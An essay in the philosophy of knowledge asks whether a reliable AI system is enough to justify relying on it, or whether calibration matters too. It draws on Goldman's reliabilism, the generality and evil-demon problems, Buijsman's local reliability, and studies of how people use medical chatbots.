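# Is reliability enough to justify relying on AI? Reliability, calibration and warranted reliance

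## The question and the terms it uses

People act on the output of AI systems in programming, medicine, law and journalism, often without checking it in full. Their reliance is warranted if they have good enough grounds for it. Whether they do is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. One answer is that people may rely on a system if it has a record of being right most of the time. This answer draws on reliabilism, a family of theories that tie justification to a process's tendency to get things right. A competing answer is that a good record is necessary but not sufficient, because the confidence the system presents and the confidence its user forms must also match how often the system is right.

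A coding assistant illustrates the difficulty. A programmer pastes in a function that fails, and the assistant replies that the bug is an off-by-one error in the loop on line 47 (the loop stops one step too early) and that changing < to <= will fix it. Suppose the assistant diagnoses 1,000 bugs in this way (the figures are invented for easy arithmetic). It names the true cause of 90% of the 800 common bugs and 40% of the 200 rare ones. That gives 720 correct diagnoses of common bugs and 80 of rare ones, so the assistant is right 80% of the time overall. Its 200 mistakes are unevenly distributed, with 80 among the 800 common bugs and 120 among the 200 rare ones.

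The assistant uses the same assured tone for every sort of bug. Programmers who need help with a bug often can't tell which sort they have, so they can't tell whether the assistant's answer has a nine in ten or a four in ten chance of being right.

The case for the more demanding answer runs in four steps:

1. Reliance on a system is warranted only if the process that produces its output is reliable.
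2. A reliable process can present the same confidence for its good outputs and its bad ones.
3. A user can hold more or less confidence in an output than the process deserves.
4. So reliability alone does not warrant reliance.

The steps condense sotto voce's *Reliabilism Applied*, an undated blog essay that is also the source of the bug on line 47. The essay states the claim clearly but provides no evidence for it. The author did not measure how real assistants express confidence or how real programmers respond. The essay is also more guarded than the first step suggests, since the author writes that reliability "may be necessary".

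The argument has a gap. Someone could grant that a reliable process can present uniform confidence and that users misjudge it, and still hold that reliability is enough for warrant. The conclusion needs the further premise that a mismatch between confidence and accuracy removes the warrant or stops it from arising. The essay asserts this premise when it says that warranted reliance requires calibration, but it does little to defend it against a reliabilist. A strict reliabilist would reject the premise and hold that a sufficiently reliable process justifies the programmer's belief about line 47, whatever the tone of the answer and however sure she feels.

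### Presentation and reception

*Presentation* is the confidence a system conveys through numbers, wording or tone, or by not mentioning doubt. *Reception* is the confidence a user forms in the output and what the user then does. The assistant's presentation is miscalibrated when it words a guess the same way as a near-certain diagnosis, and the programmer's reception is miscalibrated when she thinks a diagnosis is more likely to be correct than it is.

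According to sotto voce, the two faults compound. The programmer applies the first fix and it works. The next diagnosis has the same tone but is wrong, and the fix based on it breaks something else. Nothing in the wording would have helped her tell the success from the failure.

Faulty presentation and faulty reception can also occur separately. A programmer who has learned that the assistant does badly with timing errors in parallel code can discount its tone whenever she recognises one, so her reception may be sound even when the presentation is not. Another assistant might say that a diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, and a hurried user might apply the fix anyway. The essay concentrates on users who trust too much, but the third step of the argument also covers users who trust too little. After one bad fix, a programmer may check every diagnosis by hand, including the 720 correct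 ones for common bugs.

Both ideas are older than language models. *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, a chapter in a handbook on the philosophy of trust, reports a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Karen Jones that a "richly trustworthy" person must be able and willing to signal reliably where she is competent. Jones places a demand on how people present their competence, and automation researchers have long placed a corresponding demand on users. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), an article on automated driving, describes calibrated trust as a user's trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do and how it performs, an idea it takes from work published in 1987. People with calibrated trust neither misuse a system by relying on it too much nor leave it unused when it would help them.

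### Reliance, trust and warrant

*Reliance* means believing a system's output, or acting on it, without checking it fully. The programmer relies on the assistant when she edits line 47 without tracing the loop. sotto voce's *Trusting Machines*, the opening post of the same series, divides reliance more finely into believing an output, using it to guide one's own action, and delegating the action to the system, arguing that each needs its own standard. The broad sense suits the bug example because the programmer believes the diagnosis and acts on it in the same minute.

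Reliance does not require certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes Richard Holton's view that to rely on something happening, a person need only plan on it. The programmer can apply the fix while half expecting it to fail, so whether she relies on it is separate from how sure she is that it will work.

*Trust* is an attitude towards a source that disposes a person to rely on it. A programmer who trusts the assistant is ready to accept its next diagnosis before she has seen it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) similarly describes trust as guiding reliance when a machine is too complex for its operators to understand completely. Many philosophers think trust involves more than this. Most of them, according to the encyclopedia entry, treat it as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier tied it to the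 possibility of betrayal, since an alarm clock that breaks can disappoint its owner but cannot betray her. The four-step argument does not depend on whether a coding assistant is like the clock in this respect.

Reliance is *warranted* when it is justified given the source, the user's grounds and what is at stake, whether or not the output proves right. The diagnosis of line 47 might warrant an immediate edit to a throwaway script but not to the software of an infusion pump. The entry on trust distinguishes two things that "warranted" can mean. Trust is justified when the person has good evidence for it, and well-grounded when the one she trusts really is trustworthy. One programmer could have excellent evidence for trusting an assistant that its maker silently degraded last week. Another could have no evidence about an assistant that happens to be very good. Much of the disagreement over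 the four steps concerns the second programmer.

### Reliability, credence, calibration and discrimination

*Reliability* is the share of a process's outputs that are true or correct over a stated range of cases. In the invented figures, the assistant's reliability is 80% over all 1,000 bugs, 90% over the common ones and 40% over the rare ones, so a reliability figure is meaningful only if its range is stated. "Correct" also needs a definition because, as sotto voce points out, a fix can do exactly what the user intended and still open a security hole. Here, a diagnosis is correct if it names the true cause of the bug.

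A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A programmer who thinks there is an 80% chance that the bug is in line 47 has a credence of 0.8 in that diagnosis.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and how often answers are correct. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) give the example of a person or model that reports 75% confidence on many questions and is best calibrated when 75% of those answers are correct. The assistant gets 800 of its 1,000 diagnoses right, so it would be calibrated over the whole set if it gave each diagnosis 80% confidence.

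That figure would still not help the programmer decide which diagnoses to check, because it never varies. It lacks *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists often call this metacognitive sensitivity. A common test picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random and measures how often the right one has the higher confidence. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) applies this test to models' stated confidence.

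An assistant that gave 80% for everything would produce a tie in every such pair. If it instead gave 90% for common bugs and 40% for rare ones, it would still be calibrated, with the same answers and the same overall reliability. But the right diagnosis would have the higher figure in 54% of pairs and the lower figure in only 4%, with ties in the rest. The demand that confidence "match" accuracy is therefore ambiguous. If the two match only on average, confidence doesn't help the programmer tell which diagnoses are more likely to be right. The four-step argument needs the stronger reading, on which confidence rises and falls with the chance of being right.

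### Being warranted and being right

A person can be right without warrant. The survey *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes for no good reason that the number of stars in the universe is even. If the number is even, the belief is true, but the person still does not know that the number is even. A programmer who fixes a bug by editing a randomly chosen line of the function is in the same position.

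Reliance can also be warranted when the diagnosis is false. Suppose a programmer recognises her bug as a common one, knows that the assistant has a 90% record on bugs of that sort, and can undo the edit in seconds. She applies the fix, but her bug is one of the 80 common ones that the assistant gets wrong. Her reliance was still warranted, because she had good grounds, the assistant was reliable on common bugs, and little was at stake.

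A single outcome is therefore a poor guide to whether relying on the AI was warranted. Someone who relied on all 200 diagnoses of rare bugs would be right 80 times, and each of those successes would look just like a success with a common bug.

### Goldman's formula and its appeal

In its simplest form, *process reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable belief-forming process produced it. Most later work descends from the version Goldman (1979) set out in *What Is Justified Belief?*. He argued that good ways of forming beliefs, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, tend to produce true beliefs, while bad ways, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, tend to produce false ones. He proposed that this difference in reliability is what makes a belief justified or unjustified.

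Goldman's opening principle gives only a sufficient condition for justification: a belief is justified if a reliable cognitive process produces it. He then refined the principle for processes that start from other beliefs, such as reasoning. Good reasoning can reach false conclusions from false premises, so he required reasoning to be only *conditionally* reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its premises are true. The premises must also be justified. If the programmer reasons flawlessly from a diagnosis she had no justification for accepting, her conclusion is unjustified too.

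He set no exact threshold for reliability, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to have one. He did not require perfection, and he accepted that some justified beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets the threshold below 100% and presumably well above 50%. The assistant's 80% might meet it, but its 40% on rare bugs plainly does not.

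Applying the formula to an AI system extends it. Goldman, with some hesitation, confined belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes a program on a remote server. The encyclopedia entry describes one precedent for going further, Sanford Goldberg's argument that whether a hearer's belief is justified depends partly on how reliably the informant got the information, even if the hearer handled it faultlessly. Sotto voce treats the AI system as the process and admits that this is a simplifying assumption.

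The formula attracts people who think about opaque systems because it does not require the believer to understand the mechanism. sotto voce's *The Inherited Tools* compares this to sight, since people who cannot explain how the visual system works still form justified beliefs by looking out of the window. Under the theory, the programmer's belief about line 47 can be justified even though neither she nor the engineers who built the coding assistant can trace how billions of parameters produced that answer. The theory also turns a hard question about machine understanding into one that people can settle by testing, since anyone with a thousand solved bugs can count how many the assistant diagnoses correctly.

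Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) examines a dispute about whether people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI. Baron holds that they can if they have a sound inductive basis, while Fan holds that opacity rules such trust out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. But Baron seems to require more of the user than Goldman does, because an inductive basis is something a person has, such as a record of past diagnoses that she has seen or read about. Goldman left open whether a person with a justified belief can give any reason for it, or even knows that it is justified. He had in mind cases such as a belief that survives in memory long after the person has forgotten the evidence. So on his theory, the programmer's belief about line 47 could be justified even if she had no idea whether to check it. Critics of reliabilism have objected to this feature of the theory,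 and the programmer still has to decide whether to check the line using whatever she can find out.

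## Which process has to be reliable

To apply Goldman's formula, someone has to decide which process produced a belief and then find out how reliable that process is. The programmer's belief about line 47 came from a language model, and more specifically from this assistant, from this assistant working on Python, and from this assistant working on one kind of bug. All four descriptions are true, but the success rate can differ depending on which one is used.

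### The generality problem

Philosophers call a single event, such as the assistant's answer about line 47, a process *token*, and a repeatable kind of event a process *type*. Only a type has a success rate, because a single answer is either right or wrong. But every token belongs to many types, and the *generality problem* is that reliabilists need a principled way to choose among them. Goldman anticipated the problem in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it systematically in 1998. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a man named Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that one is growing close to his home. The process that produced his belief can be described as perception, as vision, or as the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. None of these is obviously the right description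 for measuring his reliability.

With the coding assistant, the choice of process can change whether the programmer's belief is justified. Suppose her bug is a rare one. If the process is "this assistant on any bug", its reliability is 80%, and her belief may well be justified. If the process is "this assistant on rare bugs", its reliability is 40%, and her belief is unjustified. For common bugs, the figure is 90%. All three figures are accurate for the same assistant. Narrowing the process further doesn't help, since "this assistant on this very function" might cover a single case, with a reliability of either 100% or 0%. Any true belief would then be justified, even if it came from a lucky guess.

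Reliabilists have several replies. Olsson and Jönsson identify the process by how ordinary people describe the way someone reached a belief. Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that the viewers converged on the same verbs. On this approach, the programmer's process is probably "asking the AI", which is 80% reliable. Lyons draws on psychology and classifies a process by its steps and any factor that systematically alters the processing, such as the lighting when Smith looks at the tree.

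Goldman has more recently questioned whether anyone needs a unique type. He imagines Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry, who can correctly call her technique reliable without being able to specify it. The comparison works as long as her shots are much alike. If she made 90% of her short shots and 40% of her long ones, Henry's remark would be a poor guide to whether she would make the next long one, and the programmer with an unfamiliar bug has to make a similar prediction.

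### Buijsman's case for measuring locally

Even after settling on a type of process, a reliabilist still has to say which of its cases to count. Buijsman (2023) addresses this problem in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*. He says the usual assumption is that all cases count, and he thinks AI systems show why that can't be right.

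Buijsman's main example is a person who can't see an image but whose computer tells her what it contains. She may know that the system scored above 90% on a validation set, a portion of the data that its designers held back from training. But that set is a small sample of the possible inputs, and Buijsman argues that virtually every machine learning system is unreliable across the full range. Many possible images are meaningless static, and most image classifiers can't answer "I don't know". Small alterations to an ordinary picture can also change the output completely, so that a yellow bus is classified as an ostrich.

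Image classifiers also misclassify realistic pictures. Buijsman cites a 2019 study in which Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on vehicles in different poses. It made no errors on typical poses, but it misclassified 97% of the possible poses, sometimes with high confidence. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough and an overturned fire truck a bobsled. In another collection of unaltered photographs, a classifier labelled a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel a banana.

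Yet people do seem to get justified beliefs from such systems. Buijsman points out that similar vision models steer cars fairly well on motorways, and that a simple model can predict house prices better than people can for the types of house it was trained on, though it does worse than people on other types. If those beliefs are justified and the process is unreliable over all inputs, justification must depend on reliability over a smaller range of inputs. Buijsman supports the premise that the beliefs are justified mainly by pointing to good performance in practice. Someone who accepts the four-step argument would doubt that good performance is enough for justification, and so would want more support for that premise.

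#### Why not use a finer process type?

A reliabilist could instead keep counting every case and narrow the process type from "believing this system" to "believing this system about upright vehicles". Buijsman grants that this would work in theory, but objects that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't yield such narrow types.

Comesaña, for instance, classifies a process by the evidence on which the person bases her belief. If she sees only the output, her evidence is always that the system gave that answer, whether the bus is upright or on its side. Ordinary descriptions are just as coarse, since people would say she believes it "because the AI says so". Lyons's approach gives the same result, because the program runs the same algorithm on both pictures and she handles both answers in the same way.

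Only Beebe's proposal yields finer types, by dividing a process wherever some factor changes its chance of producing a true belief. But the dividing never stops. Buijsman borrows an example from Lyons in which someone "multiplies" whole numbers by adding them. This almost always gives the wrong answer, but it works for 2 × 2. The method's success rate rises as the range of problems narrows towards 2 × 2, until it counts as perfectly reliable for that one problem.

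This argument depends on the existing accounts of process types, and a better account might allow moderately fine types without the collapse. The dispute also matters more to the theorist than to the programmer, because whether the programmer narrows the type or the range, she ends up counting the assistant's successes over cases similar to hers and has to say what makes a case similar.

#### Similar content and similar input

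Buijsman's criterion limits the range of cases in two ways. The cases must have similar *content*, because a classifier that is good at recognising hammers may be bad at recognising screens. They include cases where the system gives that kind of answer and cases where it should have but didn't. The *input* must also be similar to the actual input, which allows plausible changes such as a somewhat different face but not a face with a third eye. He suggests that a mathematical measure of distance between inputs could make this similarity precise.

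Buijsman cites a 2018 study of programs that classify gender from photographs, in which accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. By his criterion, a user can be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for an African-American woman's. He uses the same example against Graham's proposal to measure reliability in "normal circumstances". All of these faces are normal, so measuring reliability over normal faces would combine groups with different accuracy.

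Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental. He discusses Fortuna, who has seen one barn, which was yellow, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. Her method works only by luck, because she happens to be in a region where all the yellow buildings are barns and many of the other buildings are fake barns. An AI system that does well on inputs like its training data doesn't succeed by luck in this sense, because its developers trained it to do well on them. Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental reliability to later work, and says only that the range should be reasonably large but not too large.

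The bug figures show a problem with the content half of the criterion. If the assistant always names a common bug when it is wrong, it names a common bug 920 times (720 correctly and 200 wrongly) and a rare bug 80 times, always correctly. A programmer who reads "off-by-one error" and knows nothing else about her bug has one of those 920 diagnoses, of which 78% are right. The 90% figure applies only if she can tell independently that the bug is common.

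A programmer who receives a diagnosis of a rare bug is in a much better position, since every such diagnosis is right. But Buijsman also counts the 120 rare bugs that the assistant missed, which lowers the reliability for that content to 40%. Those misses matter for judging whether the assistant would catch a rare bug, but much less for deciding whether to believe a diagnosis it has already given. A local measure of reliability therefore has to fit the decision being made as well as the case.

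Even if the range is well chosen, the user may not know where its limits are. Buijsman accepts that a person who unknowingly gets an output from outside the reliable range may be blameless but is still unjustified. The user would know more if the system's confidence matched its accuracy within each group of cases, though such calibration is a separate property from reliability.

### Changes over time

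The reliability of a process also depends on the period over which it is measured. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so believing the forecast is more reliable if one counts only recent years. Frise named this the *temporality problem* in 2018, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliabilists have given it little attention.

AI systems face two versions of this problem. In one, the system stays the same and the world changes, which engineers call *concept drift*. Buijsman gives the example of programs that predicted demand for products accurately until the covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors also went wrong, because they treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious when many honest customers were making them. The old test results were still an accurate record of past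 performance, but they no longer described the process people were using.

A milder shift can lower overall reliability without changing reliability on any one kind of case. The coding assistant gets 90% of common bugs and 40% of rare ones right, so it scores 80% overall when one bug in five is rare. If the programmer moves to a team that maintains parallel code, where three bugs in five are rare, the overall score falls to 60%. Someone could have predicted the fall from separate records for common and rare bugs, but not from the overall score alone.

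In the other version, the company changes the system. Users may not know, because a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, where they tested an OpenAI model through the label "chat-latest". They warn that the label does not specify a fixed version of the model, so their results describe whichever version it pointed to on 28 July 2026.

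Users also cannot assume that a newer model is at least as good. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 ChatGPT models the same 45 patient descriptions ten times each and had them choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. They found no overall improvement with newer models, although reasoning models got better at recognising cases that needed only self-care. One version's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of the next version's, at least for this task and these models.

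### The user as part of the process

So far the user has done nothing except believe the output. Buijsman sets up his examples that way to isolate the system's contribution. Real users interpret what they read, ignore some of it and combine it with other things they know.

Schmidt and Blatt argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026) that the process that has to be reliable includes a person's interpretation of the computer's results. They object to *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018. This theory holds that a belief based on a computer's results is justified if a reliable computational process produced it. Schmidt and Blatt reply that no human belief comes from a purely computational process, because someone has to read and interpret the result, and people do this differently.

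They illustrate the point with a robot that helps emergency services explore dangerous buildings. Its object-recognition software displays "door, 100%" on the operator's screen. An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the software's limits will probably be more cautious. The same display can therefore be part of a reliable process when an expert reads it and an unreliable one when a novice does. How people read such figures is partly an experimental question, but the argument requires only that they could read them differently.

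Schmidt and Blatt call the system's own success rate "computer reliability", and that of the whole process "human-computer reliability". Computer reliability still matters because it largely determines human-computer reliability, but the whole process can be unreliable even when the system scores well. The robot also produces a map of radiation levels, which in its current design detects radiation only from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this might see no radiation on the map of a contaminated laboratory and form the dangerous false belief that the room is safe, even though the map is working as designed.

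In the bug example, the assistant's reliability is 80%, but the share of a user's beliefs that are true depends on which diagnoses she accepts. A novice who believes all 1,000 diagnoses ends up with 800 true beliefs, or 80%. An experienced programmer who recognises every rare bug, and sets the assistant's answer aside in those cases, believes 800 diagnoses, of which 720 (90%) are true. If she recognises only half of the rare bugs, and the assistant is as accurate on those as on the other half, her rate is 84%.

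Including the user reopens the generality problem. The process now belongs to types such as "experienced programmers using this assistant", "this programmer using it" and "this programmer using it at the end of a long day". Schmidt and Blatt suggest assessing reliability for groups, such as developers, trained users and average users. This is practical, but a group's average may not apply to a particular member, because a careless expert may do worse than a careful novice.

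In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Ferrario, Facchini and Durán also treat the interaction between person and machine as the process to assess. Durán, a co-founder of computational reliabilism, has thus moved in the direction that Schmidt and Blatt recommend. The paper concerns someone outside the interaction, such as a patient who must decide whether to accept a diagnosis that a doctor reached with an AI system. Ferrario and colleagues hold that the reliability of the interaction is both necessary and sufficient for the patient to be justified.

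There is also evidence that people can make a good system worse. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than 100 studies found that people working with AI often outperformed people working alone. On average, though, the combined teams did not outperform the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and on prediction tasks they did significantly worse. Testing the AI system alone would not have revealed this loss.

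### The Oxford study of medical advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured a far larger loss in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain, most without medical training, and asked each to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home.

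The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine.

Working alone from the scenarios, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. Newsmax reports that people using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. The drop was at least 60 percentage points for conditions and 12 for actions. The smaller drop for actions is less reassuring because the models alone already chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten.

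The team examined about 30 of the conversations in detail. Participants often left out information or got it wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect replies. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other listed the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

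Other conversations failed after the model replied. Some participants struggled to interpret the options it offered, misunderstood its advice or ignored it, according to The New Indian Express. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* adds that the models often mixed good advice with bad, leaving people unsure which course was safest. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from the users.

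These findings support Schmidt and Blatt's main claim and extend it. In their door example, the person contributes after the output, by reading the screen. In the Oxford study, people also shaped the output beforehand, by choosing what to type. The 94.9% figure measures what the models did with a complete written case, whereas participants had to decide which details mattered and put them into words. The two headache descriptions also suggest that a safe local range would be hard to find. They were similar inputs on any reasonable measure, but the advice differed on whether to go to hospital.

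The study is limited because participants asked about invented patients and might have behaved differently with symptoms of their own, as Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out to CNA. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA that the company had phased out the model in the study and that, according to internal data, its newer models were significantly better at health questions.

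### What newer studies add

Newer models still seem to have some of the same trouble at the start of a conversation. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message, such as a complaint of vomiting and "maybe food poisoning", and sent them to chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin dose, and none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

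When the researchers added a general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the models no longer gave early self-care advice in any of the 12 runs, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The experiment used four cases and scripted patients, so it shows that these models have the weakness but not how often it harms anyone.

Hua and colleagues also describe a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failure in such tests to their format, so this result may not apply directly to ordinary use.

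What users reveal about themselves can also affect reliability. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 20 medical review questions, using prompts that presented the user as a researcher, a clinician or a patient. The chatbots found a larger share of the studies that expert reviewers had identified when the user was presented as a researcher (42.8% on average) than as a clinician or a patient. A model answering a patient and the same model answering a researcher are therefore different process types, each with its own reliability.

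Language models can help users with medical training a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The contrast with the Oxford participants fits the view that reliability depends on the user, but the cases and tasks also differed, so training may not explain all of it. None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford experiment on the public with current models, so they don't establish how far the gap between the models and their users has narrowed.

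Training doesn't remove the problem of rare failures. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a language model that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the clinicians did not reliably catch the harmful failures that remained.

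## Is reliability necessary?

The four-step argument starts from the claim that reliance on a system is warranted only if the process that produces its output is reliable. The main reason to accept this is that a process with no tendency towards truth gives right answers only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that someone who guesses correctly could just as easily have guessed the opposite. The programmer who fixes a bug by editing a randomly chosen line is lucky in the same way.

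Beddor gives a more theoretical reason. People want both true and justified beliefs, and it would be strange if these goals were unrelated. Reliabilism connects them by holding that justified beliefs come from processes that tend to produce true ones. Its main rival, *evidentialism*, holds that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Evidentialists can say that supported beliefs are likely to be true given that evidence. Beddor replies that if evidence consists only of how things seem to a person, her well-supported beliefs could still be false far more often than true. The best-known objection to the claim that reliability is necessary describes a case where this happens and the beliefs still seem justified.

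### The new evil demon problem

Descartes imagined a demon that deceives a person about everything she perceives, and asked how anyone could rule this out. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, use the demon to argue against reliabilism. They suppose that a demon or a malevolent scientist has secretly made our perception, memory and reasoning unreliable, but that our experiences and the way we reason from them are the same as now. They conclude that our beliefs would be just as well justified as if there were no demon. Since unreliable processes would have produced those beliefs, a belief can be justified without a reliable process.

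The argument depends on judging that the deceived person is no less justified than an undeceived person with the same experiences. Lehrer and Cohen defend this judgment by treating justification as an assessment of how well someone has pursued the truth, which the deceived person has done as carefully as anyone. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, hold more generally that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things to the same extent.

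Some philosophers say that the deceived person has an excuse for her beliefs but not a justification. Beddor gives the example of a driver whose speedometer has just broken. It shows 59 mph when he is doing 61 in a 60 zone, so he breaks the speed limit but isn't to blame. Beddor doubts that this distinction fully explains the demon case, because the deceived person seems to believe what she ought to believe. When she has the experience of sipping coffee, it would be odd to advise her to believe that she isn't drinking coffee, or to have no opinion.

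In 1986, Goldman tried to accommodate the judgement by proposing to measure reliability in "normal worlds", meaning possible situations that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so the demon's victim is justified. But clairvoyance is unreliable in them, so it could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked as well as eyesight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives this as one reason the proposal never caught on.

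#### Strong and weak justification

Goldman's 1988 reply distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief is *strongly* justified only if a reliable process produced it. It is *weakly* justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. In his example, which Mattey's lecture notes, *Reliabilism*, explain in detail, someone in a pre-scientific culture makes a prediction by an approved method such as astrology. The method is unreliable, but nothing in the person's education would help him find the flaw.

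Goldman gives four conditions that together are enough for weak justification:

1. The method is unreliable.
2. The person does not believe that it is unreliable.
3. The person has no reliable way of telling that it is.
4. No process that the person considers reliable would lead them to that conclusion if they used it.

The demon's victim meets all four, so her beliefs are weakly but not strongly justified.

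BonJour objected that this doesn't capture the original judgement, which was that the deceived person is *at least as* justified as we are. Goldman gives her a different and lesser status. If he widened weak justification to cover every blameless belief, she and we would share it, but victims of brainwashing might have it too. Audi thinks the deceived person's beliefs have more in their favour than the beliefs of brainwashed people do.

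Sosa found another difficulty. Suppose a programmer believes a diagnosis that she thinks came from an assistant she considers unreliable. It actually came from a different assistant that is just as unreliable, but she has no opinion of that one and no way to form one. Goldman's conditions make her belief weakly justified, since she doesn't think the process that produced it is unreliable. Yet it is hard to call her blameless when she accepted an answer she thought came from an unreliable source.

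Lehrer and Cohen also distinguished two kinds of justification. A person is *personally* justified in a belief only if, given everything else she accepts, she is probably reliable about such matters. She is *verifically* justified if the belief would still be justified without the errors in what she accepts. The demon's victim is personally but not verifically justified, so both sides can agree that she has one good status and lacks another. They still disagree about which status should be called "justification", and about whether the one she has depends on her actual reliability or only on what she has reason to think about her reliability.

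A programmer is in a similar position to the demon's victim if a company silently degrades the assistant she uses. She has last month's excellent record and no sign that anything has changed, so her reliance seems as reasonable as that of a programmer whose assistant is still good. But she could test the assistant on twenty bugs she has already solved, whereas the demon's victim has no way to discover the deception. Whether she meets Goldman's third condition depends on how much effort a test can take and still count as "available" to her, a term he accepted is vague. The demon case therefore does less to justify her reliance than it first seems to, especially if she hasn't tested the assistant for months.

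### An unreliable generator with a good check

A more practical counterexample involves no deception. Suppose an assistant writes patches, changes to code meant to fix a bug, and only 20% of them are correct. The programmer runs each patch through a test suite, a set of programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The suite passes every correct patch and 1% of the incorrect ones.

Out of 1,000 patches, 200 are right, and all of them pass. Of the 800 wrong ones, 8 pass. That makes 208 passing patches, of which 200 are right:

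P(right, given a pass) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96

The assistant's patches are wrong four times out of five, but among those that pass the test, 25 are right for every wrong one. A programmer who accepts only passing patches therefore seems well justified, even though the assistant is unreliable.

This refutes the first step of the argument if "the process that produces its output" means the assistant alone. A reliabilist can reply that the assistant alone did not produce the programmer's belief. She believes the patch is right because the assistant wrote it *and* it passed, and that whole process is 96% reliable. Goldman's 1988 paper supports this reading. He compares adding up a column of figures once with adding it up in two different ways and believing the total only if the answers agree. He treats the double addition as a single method that includes the single addition and is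 more reliable.

The reply could make necessity trivial, because whenever reliance looks warranted, a reliabilist could enlarge the process until it includes something that makes it reliable. But a check counts as part of the process only if it affects what she believes. If she runs the tests and accepts every patch whatever the result, only 20% of the patches she accepts are right, however good the tests are. And if she sometimes misreads the results, the process must include those errors too.

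The assistant's accuracy still matters, even if someone objects that she is relying on the tests and not on the assistant. If only 2% of its patches were right, only 67% of those that passed the same suite would be right. A check can compensate for a bad generator, but how much depends on how bad the generator is and how many wrong answers the check lets through.

#### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has checks that let through almost no errors. The proof assistant Lean, for example, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results that an internal version of its Astra model found in fields such as coding theory and lattice cryptography. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then formalised each argument in Lean.

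Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without reaching a solution. The model's success rate is therefore unknown and may be low. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether these ten proofs are valid. If the model were right only 1% of the time and the checker accepted one in a million wrong proofs, an accepted proof would still have a 99.99% chance of being valid.

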